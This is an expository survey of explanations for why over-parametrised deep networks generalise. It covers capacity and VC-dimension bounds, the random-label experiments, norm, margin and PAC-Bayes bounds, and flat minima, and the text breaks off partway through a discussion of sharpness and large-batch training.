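# Norm-based and information-theoretic explanations of generalisation in over-parametrised deep networks

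## Why the number of parameters does not predict generalisation

Generalisation is a model's ability to predict well on data it was not trained on. Deep neural networks generalise well in practice, although they often have far more parameters than training examples, enough to fit even randomly assigned labels. Classical learning theory does not account for this because it ties good generalisation to limits on what a model can fit. Norm-based explanations instead rely on the size of the trained weights, usually together with how sharply the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) compared several such measures and argued for combining them. Information-theoretic explanations, which Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto developed at about the same time, rely on how little information the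 weights contain about the training set.

### Training a network

In image classification, the training set is a collection of images with their correct labels. The theory assumes that these images and all future ones come independently from the same unknown source. The training error is the fraction of the training set that the model gets wrong. Researchers care about the error on the whole source, but they can't compute it, so they estimate it with the test error, which is the fraction the model gets wrong on labelled images kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the error on the whole source minus the training error. A model with 0% training error and 14% test error has an estimated gap of 14 percentage points.

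Most of the networks in this literature are ReLU networks. With one layer of hidden units, such a network gives label j the score

score_j(x) = Σ_h v_hj · max(0, u_h · x)

Here x is the list of pixel values. Hidden unit h computes a weighted sum of them, with weights u_h, and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The score for label j is the sum of the hidden units' outputs, weighted by v_hj, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. With d inputs, H hidden units and k labels, the network has H(d + k) weights. Deeper networks add more hidden layers of the same kind.

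A tiny change in one weight usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so that number is a poor guide for adjusting weights. Practitioners therefore minimise a smooth substitute, most often the cross-entropy loss. For an image whose correct label is c, this loss equals ln Σ_i exp(s_i − s_c), where s_i is the network's score for label i. With two labels, the loss is about 0.13 if the correct label scores 2 and the other scores 0, and about 2.13 if the scores are swapped. The loss approaches zero as the correct label's lead grows, but never reaches it.

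Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) minimises the loss using only the training examples. It picks a small random batch of them, often about a hundred, computes how the loss on that batch changes with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many passes through the training data.

### Capacity and the VC dimension

In the classical account, a low training error is evidence of a low error on new data when the class of functions that training selects from is too limited to fit arbitrary labels. A good fit to the real labels is then unlikely to be an accident. The capacity of a class is, roughly, the number of examples it can fit even when the labels are random.

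The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension makes this exact for two labels. A class shatters a set of m points if, for each of the 2^m ways of labelling them, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter any three points that are not in a row, but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3, which is also the number of parameters of a linear classifier in the plane. This agreement does not hold in general. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the sine curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension.

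The VC dimension of a ReLU network depends on both its parameter count and its depth. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest VC dimension of a network with W parameters and L layers lies between constant multiples of W·L·log(W/L) and W·L·log W. Up to logarithmic factors, this is depth times parameter count. Their lower-bound construction stores labels in the binary digits of the weights and uses additional layers to read out more digits, so a deep network can recover many labels from one weight.

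An explicit form of the classical guarantee appears in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025). For N training examples and VC dimension D, with probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap is at most

√( (8/N) · ln( 4((2N)^D + 1) / δ ) )

For a linear classifier with ten parameters, 55,000 examples and δ = 5%, the formula allows a gap of about 13 percentage points, which is loose but useful. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) reports results for a network with a single hidden layer of 600 units. It was trained on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The network had 471,000 parameters and a measured test error of 1.8%. The best available upper bound on its VC dimension was 26 million, and with that value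 the formula allows a gap of about 210, even though the gap cannot exceed 1.

A sharper estimate of the VC dimension would not make these guarantees informative. Dziugaite and Roy note that the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least the number of parameters, and that uniform guarantees of this kind need at least as many examples as the VC dimension to be informative. On MNIST, 72 hidden units in the first layer are already too many, because with 784 pixels per image they have 56,448 incoming weights.

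### The random-label experiment

An architecture can express a huge class of functions, but SGD might only ever reach a small, well-behaved part of it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained again with the same architecture, learning rates and optimiser. Random labels have no pattern to find, so a procedure confined to simple functions would have been left with a high training error.

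Training did not get stuck. The table gives the results without explicit regularisation (added devices to discourage over-fitting). Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image; the other two connect every unit to every unit in the next layer. All five reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, compared with 10% for guessing.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
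|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception, no batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100.0% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Randomising the labels, with nothing else changed, raised the small Inception network's generalisation gap from 14 percentage points to 90. Training took longer on random labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels with no change to its settings. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. With only some of the labels randomised, they still fitted the whole training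 set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So a network can learn the remaining pattern while also fitting the noise.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct examples with d inputs each. They project the examples onto a line so that no two coincide, and number them from left to right. They then give each hidden unit a threshold just before one example, so that the first example activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. The outgoing weights can then be set in order, because each one corrects the output for its own example without changing the outputs for earlier examples. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this network needs 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

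Adding explicit regularisation to the classical account does not explain generalisation either. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on the test set with random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 85.75% without either, so most of its generalisation does not depend on them. Regularisation also does not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. The ImageNet network still reached 91.18% training accuracy on random labels with weight decay and dropout, which randomly disables units during training. AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay.

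### What the experiment refutes, and what it leaves standing

*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) points out that a quantity with the same value for training on real and random labels cannot explain why one generalises and the other does not. The VC dimension fails this test because it depends only on the architecture. Rademacher complexity also fails. It measures how closely, on average, the best function in a class can match random plus and minus signs on the training inputs. A class that can match them all scores the maximum of 1, which gives only a trivial bound. Uniform stability, the most that the loss can change when one training example is swapped for another, fails because it takes no account of the actual labels. The argument that SGD can reach only a small set of functions also fails in its simplest form,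 because that set contains a function that fits each random labelling that has been tried.

The capacity theorems still hold. But Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) stress in *Generalization in Deep Learning* that the theorems prove low capacity is sufficient for a small generalisation gap, not that it is necessary. Results in the other direction show only that some bad data distributions exist, and photographs of cats and lorries need not come from one of them. On this view, it is not paradoxical for a high-capacity network to generalise well. Kawaguchi and colleagues add that a held-out validation set already guarantees good performance. With 10,000 validation images and a choice among a billion candidate models, the true error exceeds the validation error by at most 6.94 percentage points, with probability at least 0.9. This guarantee does not explain why training produces networks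 with low validation error, and the paper leaves open why good architectures are so easy to find.

The experiment also does not rule out quantities that depend on the particular function that training found. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that bounds using the margin, the lead of the correct label's score over the best wrong one, are not yet excluded. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the test with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. It found that the inner layers had low rank after training on true labels (their weight matrices acted along few independent directions) and much higher rank after training on random ones.

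### What a better measure must do

A complexity measure M assigns a non-negative number to each function in the class, and this number may also depend on the training set. One can then consider the capacity of only the functions with M at or below some level α. This restricted class may have low capacity even when the full class can fit anything, and if the trained network belongs to it, the classical reasoning applies again.

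Neyshabur and colleagues require a complexity measure to meet two conditions: low complexity must be sufficient to guarantee generalisation, and the networks that people train in practice must have low complexity. A measure that assigned zero to every function would meet only the second condition. A low parameter count does guarantee generalisation, but real networks do not have one. For trained networks to have low complexity, the optimiser must favour low-complexity solutions, and such solutions must be able to fit real data.

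The explanation given by Neyshabur and colleagues depends heavily on an assumption about real data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations of this type present a substantive assumption about the data as if it were a general principle of preferring simplicity. They argue that the theorems concern classes of functions, and that none shows that an individual function with small weights is more likely to be right. The objection is fair against looser appeals to simplicity, but it has less force here because Neyshabur and colleagues state their assumption openly.

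They then name three observations that a good measure should help to explain:

- The same architecture reaches zero training error on true labels and on random ones. The measure should be much lower for the network trained on true labels.
- Adding hidden units can reduce the error on new data even after the training error has reached zero. The measure should fall as the network grows.
- Two optimisation methods, or two settings of one method, can both reach zero training error on the same data with the same architecture and still generalise differently. The measure should be lower for the solution that generalises better.

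The evidence on network size comes from *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014), which trained networks with one hidden layer on 50,000 MNIST images, shrunk to 100 pixels, with no explicit regularisation. Thirty-two hidden units, or 3,520 weights, were enough for zero training error. More units could not improve the fit, and under the classical account they should have worsened over-fitting. Test error kept falling instead, and the gap between training and test error did not grow even when the weights outnumbered the training examples. With training sets of 2,000 images and 5% random labels, test error still fell as the networks grew.

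Among solutions with zero training error, those that SGD finds with large batches tend to generalise worse than those it finds with small batches. The architecture and training set are the same in both cases, so no measure that depends only on them can explain the difference. Comparing batch sizes is also a harder test of a measure than comparing networks trained on true and random labels, whose test accuracies differ by as much as 76 percentage points, so that even a crude measure might separate them.

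### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Researchers instead proposed explaining generalisation by the norm of the weights, the flatness of the loss minimum around them, and the information they contain about the training set. Defining the last two precisely requires three quantities from information theory, all measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

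Entropy measures how uncertain a random quantity is. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.33.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P. It is defined as KL(Q‖P) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x)/p(x) ), with an integral in place of the sum for continuous quantities such as weights. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If Q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and P is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37 nats. The order matters, because swapping the coins gives 0.51 nats.

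The mutual information between two random variables X and Y measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is the entropy of X minus the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Equivalently, it is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of X and Y from the product of their marginal distributions. If X is a fair coin toss and Y is a report of it that is wrong 10% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats.

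In the random-label experiment on CIFAR-10, each label is chosen at random from ten classes and has an entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, so the 50,000 labels have a total entropy of about 115,000 nats. Running a network that fits every label on the images recovers all the labels, so its weights must contain at least that much information about them.

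## Weight norms and margins as measures of capacity

A norm measures the size of a vector or a matrix. The argument for judging networks by the norm of their weights comes from linear classifiers, where the size of the weights limits capacity regardless of their number.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, computes w·x and predicts its sign. On an example with label y, the margin here is the product y(w·x), which is positive if the prediction is right. Dividing the margin by ‖w‖, the Euclidean length of w, gives the distance from the example to the decision boundary.

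Suppose that all inputs have length at most B, all weight vectors have length at most Λ, and these classifiers can fit m examples with a margin of at least γ whatever the labels. For each labelling, some w then satisfies Σ y_i(w·x_i) ≥ mγ. The left side equals w·(Σ y_i x_i), which is at most Λ times the length of Σ y_i x_i. If the labels are random, the cross terms cancel on average, so the average squared length of that sum is Σ‖x_i‖², which is at most mB². At least one labelling therefore gives a sum no longer than B√m. For that labelling mγ ≤ ΛB√m, and so

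m ≤ (BΛ/γ)²

This limit does not depend on the number of input dimensions. If the input vectors have length 1, the weight vector has length 5 and the margin is 1, the limit is 25 examples, whether an image has a hundred pixels or a million. According to *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017), Vapnik proposed large-margin linear classifiers in 1982, and Shawe-Taylor and colleagues proved the first rigorous generalisation bounds for them in 1998. Researchers working on norm-based theories of deep learning are looking for a similar result for networks with many layers.

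### Norms for a whole network

A network with L layers has L weight matrices. The matrix W_i contains the weights into layer i, with one row for each of that layer's h_i units. Three kinds of norm recur in this literature:

- The Frobenius norm ‖W_i‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- The spectral norm ‖W_i‖₂ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.
- A path norm describes all the layers together. A path runs from one input through one unit in each hidden layer to one output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. The ℓ1 path norm, P₁, is the sum of the absolute values of all paths. The ℓ2 path norm, P₂, is the square root of the sum of their squares.

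The spectral norm of a matrix never exceeds its Frobenius norm and can be much smaller. For example, the h × h identity matrix has spectral norm 1, because it leaves every vector's length unchanged, and Frobenius norm √h. A large network has too many paths to list, but one forward pass is enough to compute the path norm P₂. If every weight is squared and every input is set to 1, the outputs sum to P₂².

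Neyshabur and colleagues give a capacity bound for each norm. In the table, γ is the margin and ∏ is a product over all layers. The table omits a factor for the size of the inputs.

| Measure | Capacity bound is proportional to | Explicit dependence on width |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norms | 4^L · ∏‖W_i‖_F² / γ² | none |
| ℓ1 path norm | 4^L · P₁² / γ² | none |
| ℓ2 path norm | 4^L · ∏h_i · P₂² / γ² | product of the widths |
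| Spectral norms | ∏h_i · ∏‖W_i‖₂² / γ² | product of the widths |

With a single layer and a single output, the Frobenius bound matches the linear result except for the factor of 4. Every bound in the table can grow exponentially with depth. For ten layers, 4^L is about a million. If the nine hidden layers have 1,000 units each and there are ten outputs, the product of the widths is 10^28. The norms also multiply across layers, so a Frobenius norm of 2 in each of ten layers contributes another factor of about a million. Neyshabur and colleagues note that some exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable without further conditions on the weights, although 4^L may be too pessimistic. The ℓ2 path norm also needs its width factor, but they were unsure whether the spectral norm needs one.

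### Why a norm means nothing without a margin

Dividing every weight in an L-layer ReLU network by a positive constant c divides all its scores by c^L. The highest score remains the highest, so the network makes the same mistakes however small its norm becomes. A small norm alone therefore guarantees nothing about the error rate.

Training pushes the norm up. The cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights still reduce the loss. Doubling all the weights of a three-layer network multiplies the correct label's lead in score over the other labels by eight. With two labels and a lead of 2, the loss drops from 0.13 to about 0.0000001, and no prediction changes. Continued training drives the norm towards infinity, so the norm's final value depends mostly on when training stopped. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that comparing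 the raw norms of networks trained by different methods is meaningless.

Dividing by the margin solves this problem. Multiplying all the weights by c multiplies both ∏‖W_i‖_F² and γ² by c^(2L), so their ratio stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) stresses that a margin bound is valid only if the margin is also normalised by the norm. Otherwise, scaling up the weights could make the margin very large and the bound close to zero without changing the error.

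Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and found that the product of the spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, while the same product divided by the margin declined. The raw margins looked similar whether the network had learned true or random labels, but they separated clearly once divided by a norm-based complexity.

Each training example has its own margin, so a capacity bound needs one value to represent them all. The smallest margin can depend on a single odd or mislabelled image, and it tends to fall as the training set grows. Neyshabur and colleagues instead use the 5th percentile, which lets 2,500 of 50,000 images have smaller margins. Other cut-offs between 0.1% and 10% hardly changed their comparisons. Margin bounds allow such a choice because they treat every training example with a margin below the chosen value, γ, as an error.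 A larger γ reduces the complexity term but increases the number of these errors.

### Rescaling and the two-weight network

Dividing by the margin does not remove a second ambiguity, which the smallest possible ReLU network already shows:

f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁ · x)

With (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), the network outputs x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. With (10, 0.1) it computes the same function, because the ReLU preserves the factor of 10 and the outgoing weight cancels it. The product of the weights along the only path is 1 in both cases, but the sum of the squared weights rises from 2 to 100.01. This fifty-fold increase is unrelated to generalisation, because the network's margins and its error on new data stay the same.

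The product of the layers' norms is still 1 in this example, but rescaling can change it once a layer has two units. Suppose there are two hidden units whose weights are all 1, so that the network outputs 2x for positive inputs. The product of the squared Frobenius norms is 2 × 2 = 4. Rescaling one unit by 10 gives the layers squared norms of 101 and 1.01, which raises the product to 102.01, while P₁ remains 2. The spectral norms change in the same way as the Frobenius norms here, because the two are equal for a layer that is a single row or column.

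Rescaling a unit does not change path norms, because it multiplies one weight on each path through the unit and divides the next by the same number. Neyshabur and colleagues describe the path norm as a minimum over all rescalings. In a network with one output, each layer has a largest sum of absolute incoming weights at any unit, and P₁ is the smallest product of these layer maxima that rescaling can produce. Norms that do change under rescaling still give valid upper bounds, but those bounds are needlessly loose when the weights are badly balanced.

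### Why controlling the Lipschitz constant is not enough

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the corresponding change in its input. The ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. This suggests a simpler account, that small norms help only because they limit how quickly the output can change with the input.

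A bound on the Lipschitz constant alone does not explain generalisation, because the class of all functions that satisfy it has too much capacity. If the constant is C, two inputs can have opposite labels with margin γ only if they are at least a distance of order γ/C apart. Points spaced this far apart can have any labels, and the number of them that fit in the input space grows exponentially with its dimension, n. Neyshabur and colleagues cite a result by Luxburg and Bousquet in which capacity grows as (C/γ)^n. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, even C/γ = 2 gives about 10^236. A related approach, which divides the input space into regions where the loss barely changes, has the same exponential dependence on n.

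The Lipschitz constant of a linear classifier is ‖w‖, the same norm that limits its capacity to (BΛ/γ)². That limit is small because the classifier is also linear, whereas an arbitrary function with the same Lipschitz constant can change slope anywhere. Any useful bound for networks must likewise use their layered structure as well as their smoothness.

### From group norms to spectral norms

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, asked which norms limit capacity regardless of network size. They studied group norms, which apply an ℓp norm, (Σ|w|^p)^(1/p), to each unit's incoming weights and then an ℓq norm across units. A limit on each unit separately controls capacity for networks of any size only if it uses the ℓ1 norm. A limit on all the weights together does so only for p ≤ 2, even if the depth is bounded. *Implicit Regularization in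 Deep Learning* (2017) states that these restrictions apply to networks with more than two layers, and leaves open whether norm control can be independent of depth.

A calculation suggests why a per-unit limit on the ℓ2 norm is too weak. A unit with H incoming weights of 1/√H has an ℓ2 norm of 1, but if all its inputs equal 1, its output is √H, so wider layers can produce larger outputs without breaking the limit. *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* (2018) applies the 2015 results to the ℓ2 path norm and obtains a bound with a factor of (4H)^(L−1) under a square root, where H is the width of the hidden layers. For three layers and a width of 512, this factor is about 4.2 million before the square root is taken.

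Golowich and colleagues later improved the Frobenius bound by replacing the factor 4^L with L. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) point out that the product of the norms can still grow exponentially with L. If each matrix has rank r and its nonzero singular values all equal 1, its squared Frobenius norm is r and the product of these squared norms is r^L. With rank 20 and ten layers, that is about 10^13, even though no layer lengthens any vector.

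Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky avoided this by multiplying only the spectral norms across layers and adding up everything else. Their spectral complexity for a ReLU network is

R = ∏‖W_i‖₂ · ( Σ ( ‖W_i − M_i‖_(2,1) / ‖W_i‖₂ )^(2/3) )^(3/2)

The (2,1) norm here is the sum, over the units in a layer, of the lengths of their incoming weight vectors. The reference matrices M_i are fixed in advance and can be zero, or the identity for a residual network, whose layers add their output to their input. With high probability, the error on new data is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin of γ or less, plus a term of order B·R/(γ√n) for n examples, up to logarithmic factors. Apart from those factors, the bound does not depend explicitly on the number of layers, units or classes. If the spectral norms are close to 1, the bound also does not grow exponentially with depth.

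This bound is more than a Lipschitz bound because it multiplies the product of the spectral norms by a second factor. The proof constructs, layer by layer, a finite collection of networks such that every network within the norm limits gives nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as one in the collection. The second factor comes from counting the weight matrices needed at each layer to build this collection.

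Bartlett and colleagues also proved a lower bound, proportional to r, on the Rademacher complexity of the class of networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most r. An upper bound on that complexity therefore cannot drop the product entirely, but the result does not show that the other terms in R are necessary. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, object that lower bounds of this kind reflect the scale of the outputs more than the complexity of the class. These lower bounds do not cover the case where the spectral norms are around 1 or the loss is bounded. Classification error is bounded, so the lower bound does not rule out better guarantees on it.

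### A proof by adding noise to the weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar bound by a shorter route. A PAC-Bayes bound is a guarantee for a randomised predictor, in this case the trained network with random noise added to its weights. It limits the predictor's error in terms of its training error and a KL divergence. The divergence is that of the distribution of the noisy weights from a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. The proof has four steps:

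1. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise moves every score by less than γ/4 on all inputs. The lead of one label over another then changes by less than γ/2, so the margin can absorb the noise. The guarantee for the noisy network then carries over to the trained network, provided that training examples with margins of γ or less count as errors.
2. Let U_i be the noise in layer i. If its spectral norm is at most ‖W_i‖₂/L in every layer, the output changes by at most e·B·∏‖W_i‖₂·Σ(‖U_i‖₂/‖W_i‖₂). The other layers can stretch the noise from layer i by at most their own spectral norms, and the constant e ≈ 2.72 covers the compounding, since (1 + 1/L)^L < e.
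3. Rescaling whole layers gives them all the same spectral norm, β, without changing the function. For layers of width h, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a spectral norm of at most σ√(2h ln(4Lh)) in every layer, with probability at least one half. The condition in step 1 then holds for a σ of order γ / (L·B·β^(L−1)·√(h ln(Lh))).
4. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same σ, the KL divergence is at most Σ‖W_i‖_F²/(2σ²). Substituting the value of σ gives the bound.

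The prior may not depend on the trained weights, but σ depends on β. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore prove the bound for a grid of values of β fixed in advance, fine enough that one always lies close to the true value, and pay a small logarithmic price for covering them all. The complexity term in the final bound is of order

√( B²·L²·h·ln(Lh) · ∏‖W_i‖₂² · Σ(‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂²) / (γ²·n) )

The ratio ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂² lies between 1 and the rank of the matrix. It is a soft count of the directions in which the matrix acts strongly.

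For dense weight matrices, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter than the bound in the first preprint of Bartlett and colleagues, which used the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the revised bound of Bartlett and colleagues, which uses the (2,1) norm, is never worse than the PAC-Bayes bound up to logarithmic factors. The PAC-Bayes proof also links norms directly to flatness, because it depends on how much noise the trained weights can tolerate.

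According to the same paper, even in the most favourable case, where B²·∏‖W_i‖₂²/γ² is about 1, its bound can improve on the VC dimension only if the ratio ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂² is well below h/L, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten layers of 1,000 units, h/L is 100. A matrix that stretches all directions equally has a ratio of 1,000, so the bound is an improvement only if training concentrates each layer's action in relatively few directions.

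### The refinements of 2025 and 2026

Networks trained on true labels tend to have inner layers of low rank, and Ledent and colleagues use this in their bound. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. For each layer, the bound uses the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power p between 0 and 2. As p approaches zero, this sum approaches the rank, and the influence of the product of the spectral norms disappears. The proof splits each matrix into two parts at a singular-value threshold. Few singular values lie above the threshold, so parameter counting adds little to the bound for that part, and the rest has a small norm. One can choose p separately for each layer after training.

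At p = 0, a layer of width 1,000 and rank 20 adds about 40,000 to the required number of examples, before factors for depth and logarithms, instead of the million that its parameter count would give. But at larger p the bound still depends somewhat on width, so it never quite reduces to the purely norm-based bound.

Nong and Ledent apply the same split to individual weights instead of singular values. In the limit, their bound depends on the depth and the number of non-zero weights, again without the product of the spectral norms. The two approaches suit different matrices. A square diagonal matrix of size h with full rank has only h non-zero entries, so it contributes about h² to the rank-based bound but h to the sparsity-based bound. These contributions are reversed for a rank-one matrix with no zero entries. Nong and Ledent tested their bound on networks trained with a penalty that encourages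 sparse weights, so the results do not show how much the bound would benefit from ordinary training.

The PAC-Bayes proof has a different weakness in that it adds equal noise to every weight, even though some directions affect the output far more than others. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) chooses the shape of the noise to minimise the KL divergence, with less noise in sensitive directions. It also limits the change in the output directly instead of first bounding the spectral norm of the noise, which removes the factor ln(Lh). In the simplest version, however, h² replaces h, so the bound is looser for wide networks.

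If only K directions matter in each layer, where K is the number of outputs, then K replaces h·ln(Lh). For a ten-class network with ten layers of 1,000 units, this replaces about 9,200 with 10. Yi and colleagues caution that this sharper form holds only for networks whose sensitivity has that structure, and that others need the h² version. Both versions still contain the product of the spectral norms.

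Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, replace the product with a property of the features, the outputs of each layer on the data. For a network with layer widths d_l, their simplified bound on the generalisation gap is of order

√( (1/n) · Σ (d_l + d_(l−1)) · r_l )

Here r_l is the effective rank of the features entering layer l, the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. The spectral norms of later layers still influence which directions count, but only weakly if the features' variation falls off quickly from one direction to the next. Li and Xu show that relaxing their bound gives a typical spectral-norm bound, which in some cases is exponentially larger.

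Their unconditional theorem, however, depends on features over the unknown data distribution as well as on the training set. To compute the bound from the training set alone, one has to assume that the directions seen there capture nearly all the variation in new data. Whether ordinary properties of learned features imply this assumption is an open problem.

In Li and Xu's tests on MNIST, widening the adjustable hidden layers from 64 to 4,096 units reduced their complexity measure from 64 million to 48 million, while the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues grew almost fivefold. The measured generalisation gap was 2.05 percentage points at the smallest width and 2.10 at the largest, with no steady trend in between. The decline in Li and Xu's measure therefore did not correspond to better generalisation in these networks.

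## Flat minima, and why flatness must be combined with norm

The PAC-Bayes proof of the spectral-norm bound works because a trained network can tolerate some noise in its weights. Flatness measures this tolerance directly. A minimum of the training loss is flat, or wide, if small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little, and sharp if they raise it a lot.

### The description-length argument

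Hinton and van Camp (1993) argued in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs in the training set. They relied on the minimum description length principle, under which the best model of some data minimises the combined length of the model's description and the corrections to its errors.

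Suppose a sender knows the training inputs and correct outputs, while a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights and then, for each example, the difference between the network's output and the correct one. If they have agreed in advance on a probability for every possible weight value, an efficient code uses −ln p nats for a value with probability p. If the agreed distribution is a zero-mean Gaussian and every weight is rounded to the same precision, the code length of the weights is a constant plus a multiple of their squared norm. Minimising the total message length then amounts to ordinary weight decay.

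Rounding all weights to the same precision wastes digits, because some weights can be far off without affecting the predictions much. Hinton and van Camp therefore gave each weight a Gaussian distribution Q instead of a single value, and showed that sending it takes a net message length of KL(Q‖P), where P is a distribution agreed between sender and receiver. The sender uses random bits to draw a precise value from Q, then encodes that value in full using P. Once the receiver has reconstructed the correct outputs, it can rerun the sender's training, recover Q, and work out which random bits the sender used. Because the message has also delivered those bits, their number is subtracted from its length.

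If Q has mean w and standard deviation s, and P has mean zero and standard deviation τ, the cost is

KL(Q‖P) = ln(τ/s) + (s² + w² − τ²) / (2τ²)

With τ = 1, the formula gives 4.23 nats for a weight of 0.5 if it tolerates noise of only 0.01, and 0.44 nats if it tolerates noise of 0.5. The formula depends on both the tolerance s and the squared weight w².

In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* and, at greater length, *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber kept the tolerance but dropped the agreed distribution. They took the largest box around the trained weights within which the training error stays acceptable. If Δ_i is half the width of the box along weight i, the description length is −Σ log Δ_i, so a weight that tolerates ten times as much error needs one fewer decimal digit. Their algorithm minimised the training error plus a multiple of this length. On a two-class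 problem with 200 noisy training examples, where the lowest possible error is 9.27%, ten conventionally trained networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and ten trained with the new method ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. The new method had switched off all but one hidden unit, which was enough for this task, so the result is weak evidence about large networks on hard problems.

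A counting argument shows why a short description should help. Suppose the code is fixed before anyone sees the data, and no codeword is the beginning of another. At most 2^K networks then have descriptions of K bits or fewer. A network whose true error exceeds ε classifies m independent examples correctly with probability at most e^(−εm). Summing over all 2^K networks shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such network that fits the training set perfectly has a true error of at most (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is below 7% for a description of 5,000 bits, but it exceeds 100% for one of 100,000 bits and so gives no guarantee.

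This argument requires a code fixed in advance, and the length of a weight's description under such a code depends on the weight's size as well as its tolerance. Writing a weight of 1,000 to the nearest unit takes as many digits as writing a weight of 1 to the nearest thousandth. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber presented the absence of an explicit prior as an advantage, but their measure gives the weight of 1,000 a much shorter description. They also had to assume that minima of the training error lie close to the weights that training on the whole data source would favour, and that those weights do not have to be exact.

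Arguments from short descriptions can apply to large modern networks. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) found that deep networks can compress their training data even when the compressed size includes the bits needed to encode the parameters.

### Worst-case sharpness and large batches

Researchers can compare the flatness of minima using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures along all the weight axes. A small step of length ε from a minimum in the most sharply curved direction raises the loss by about ½λε².

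Computing the eigenvalues of a large network is expensive, so Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, searched for the worst nearby point instead. They allowed each weight w_i to move by up to ε(|w_i| + 1), and defined sharpness as

100 × (highest training loss in this box − loss at the minimum) / (1 + loss at the minimum)

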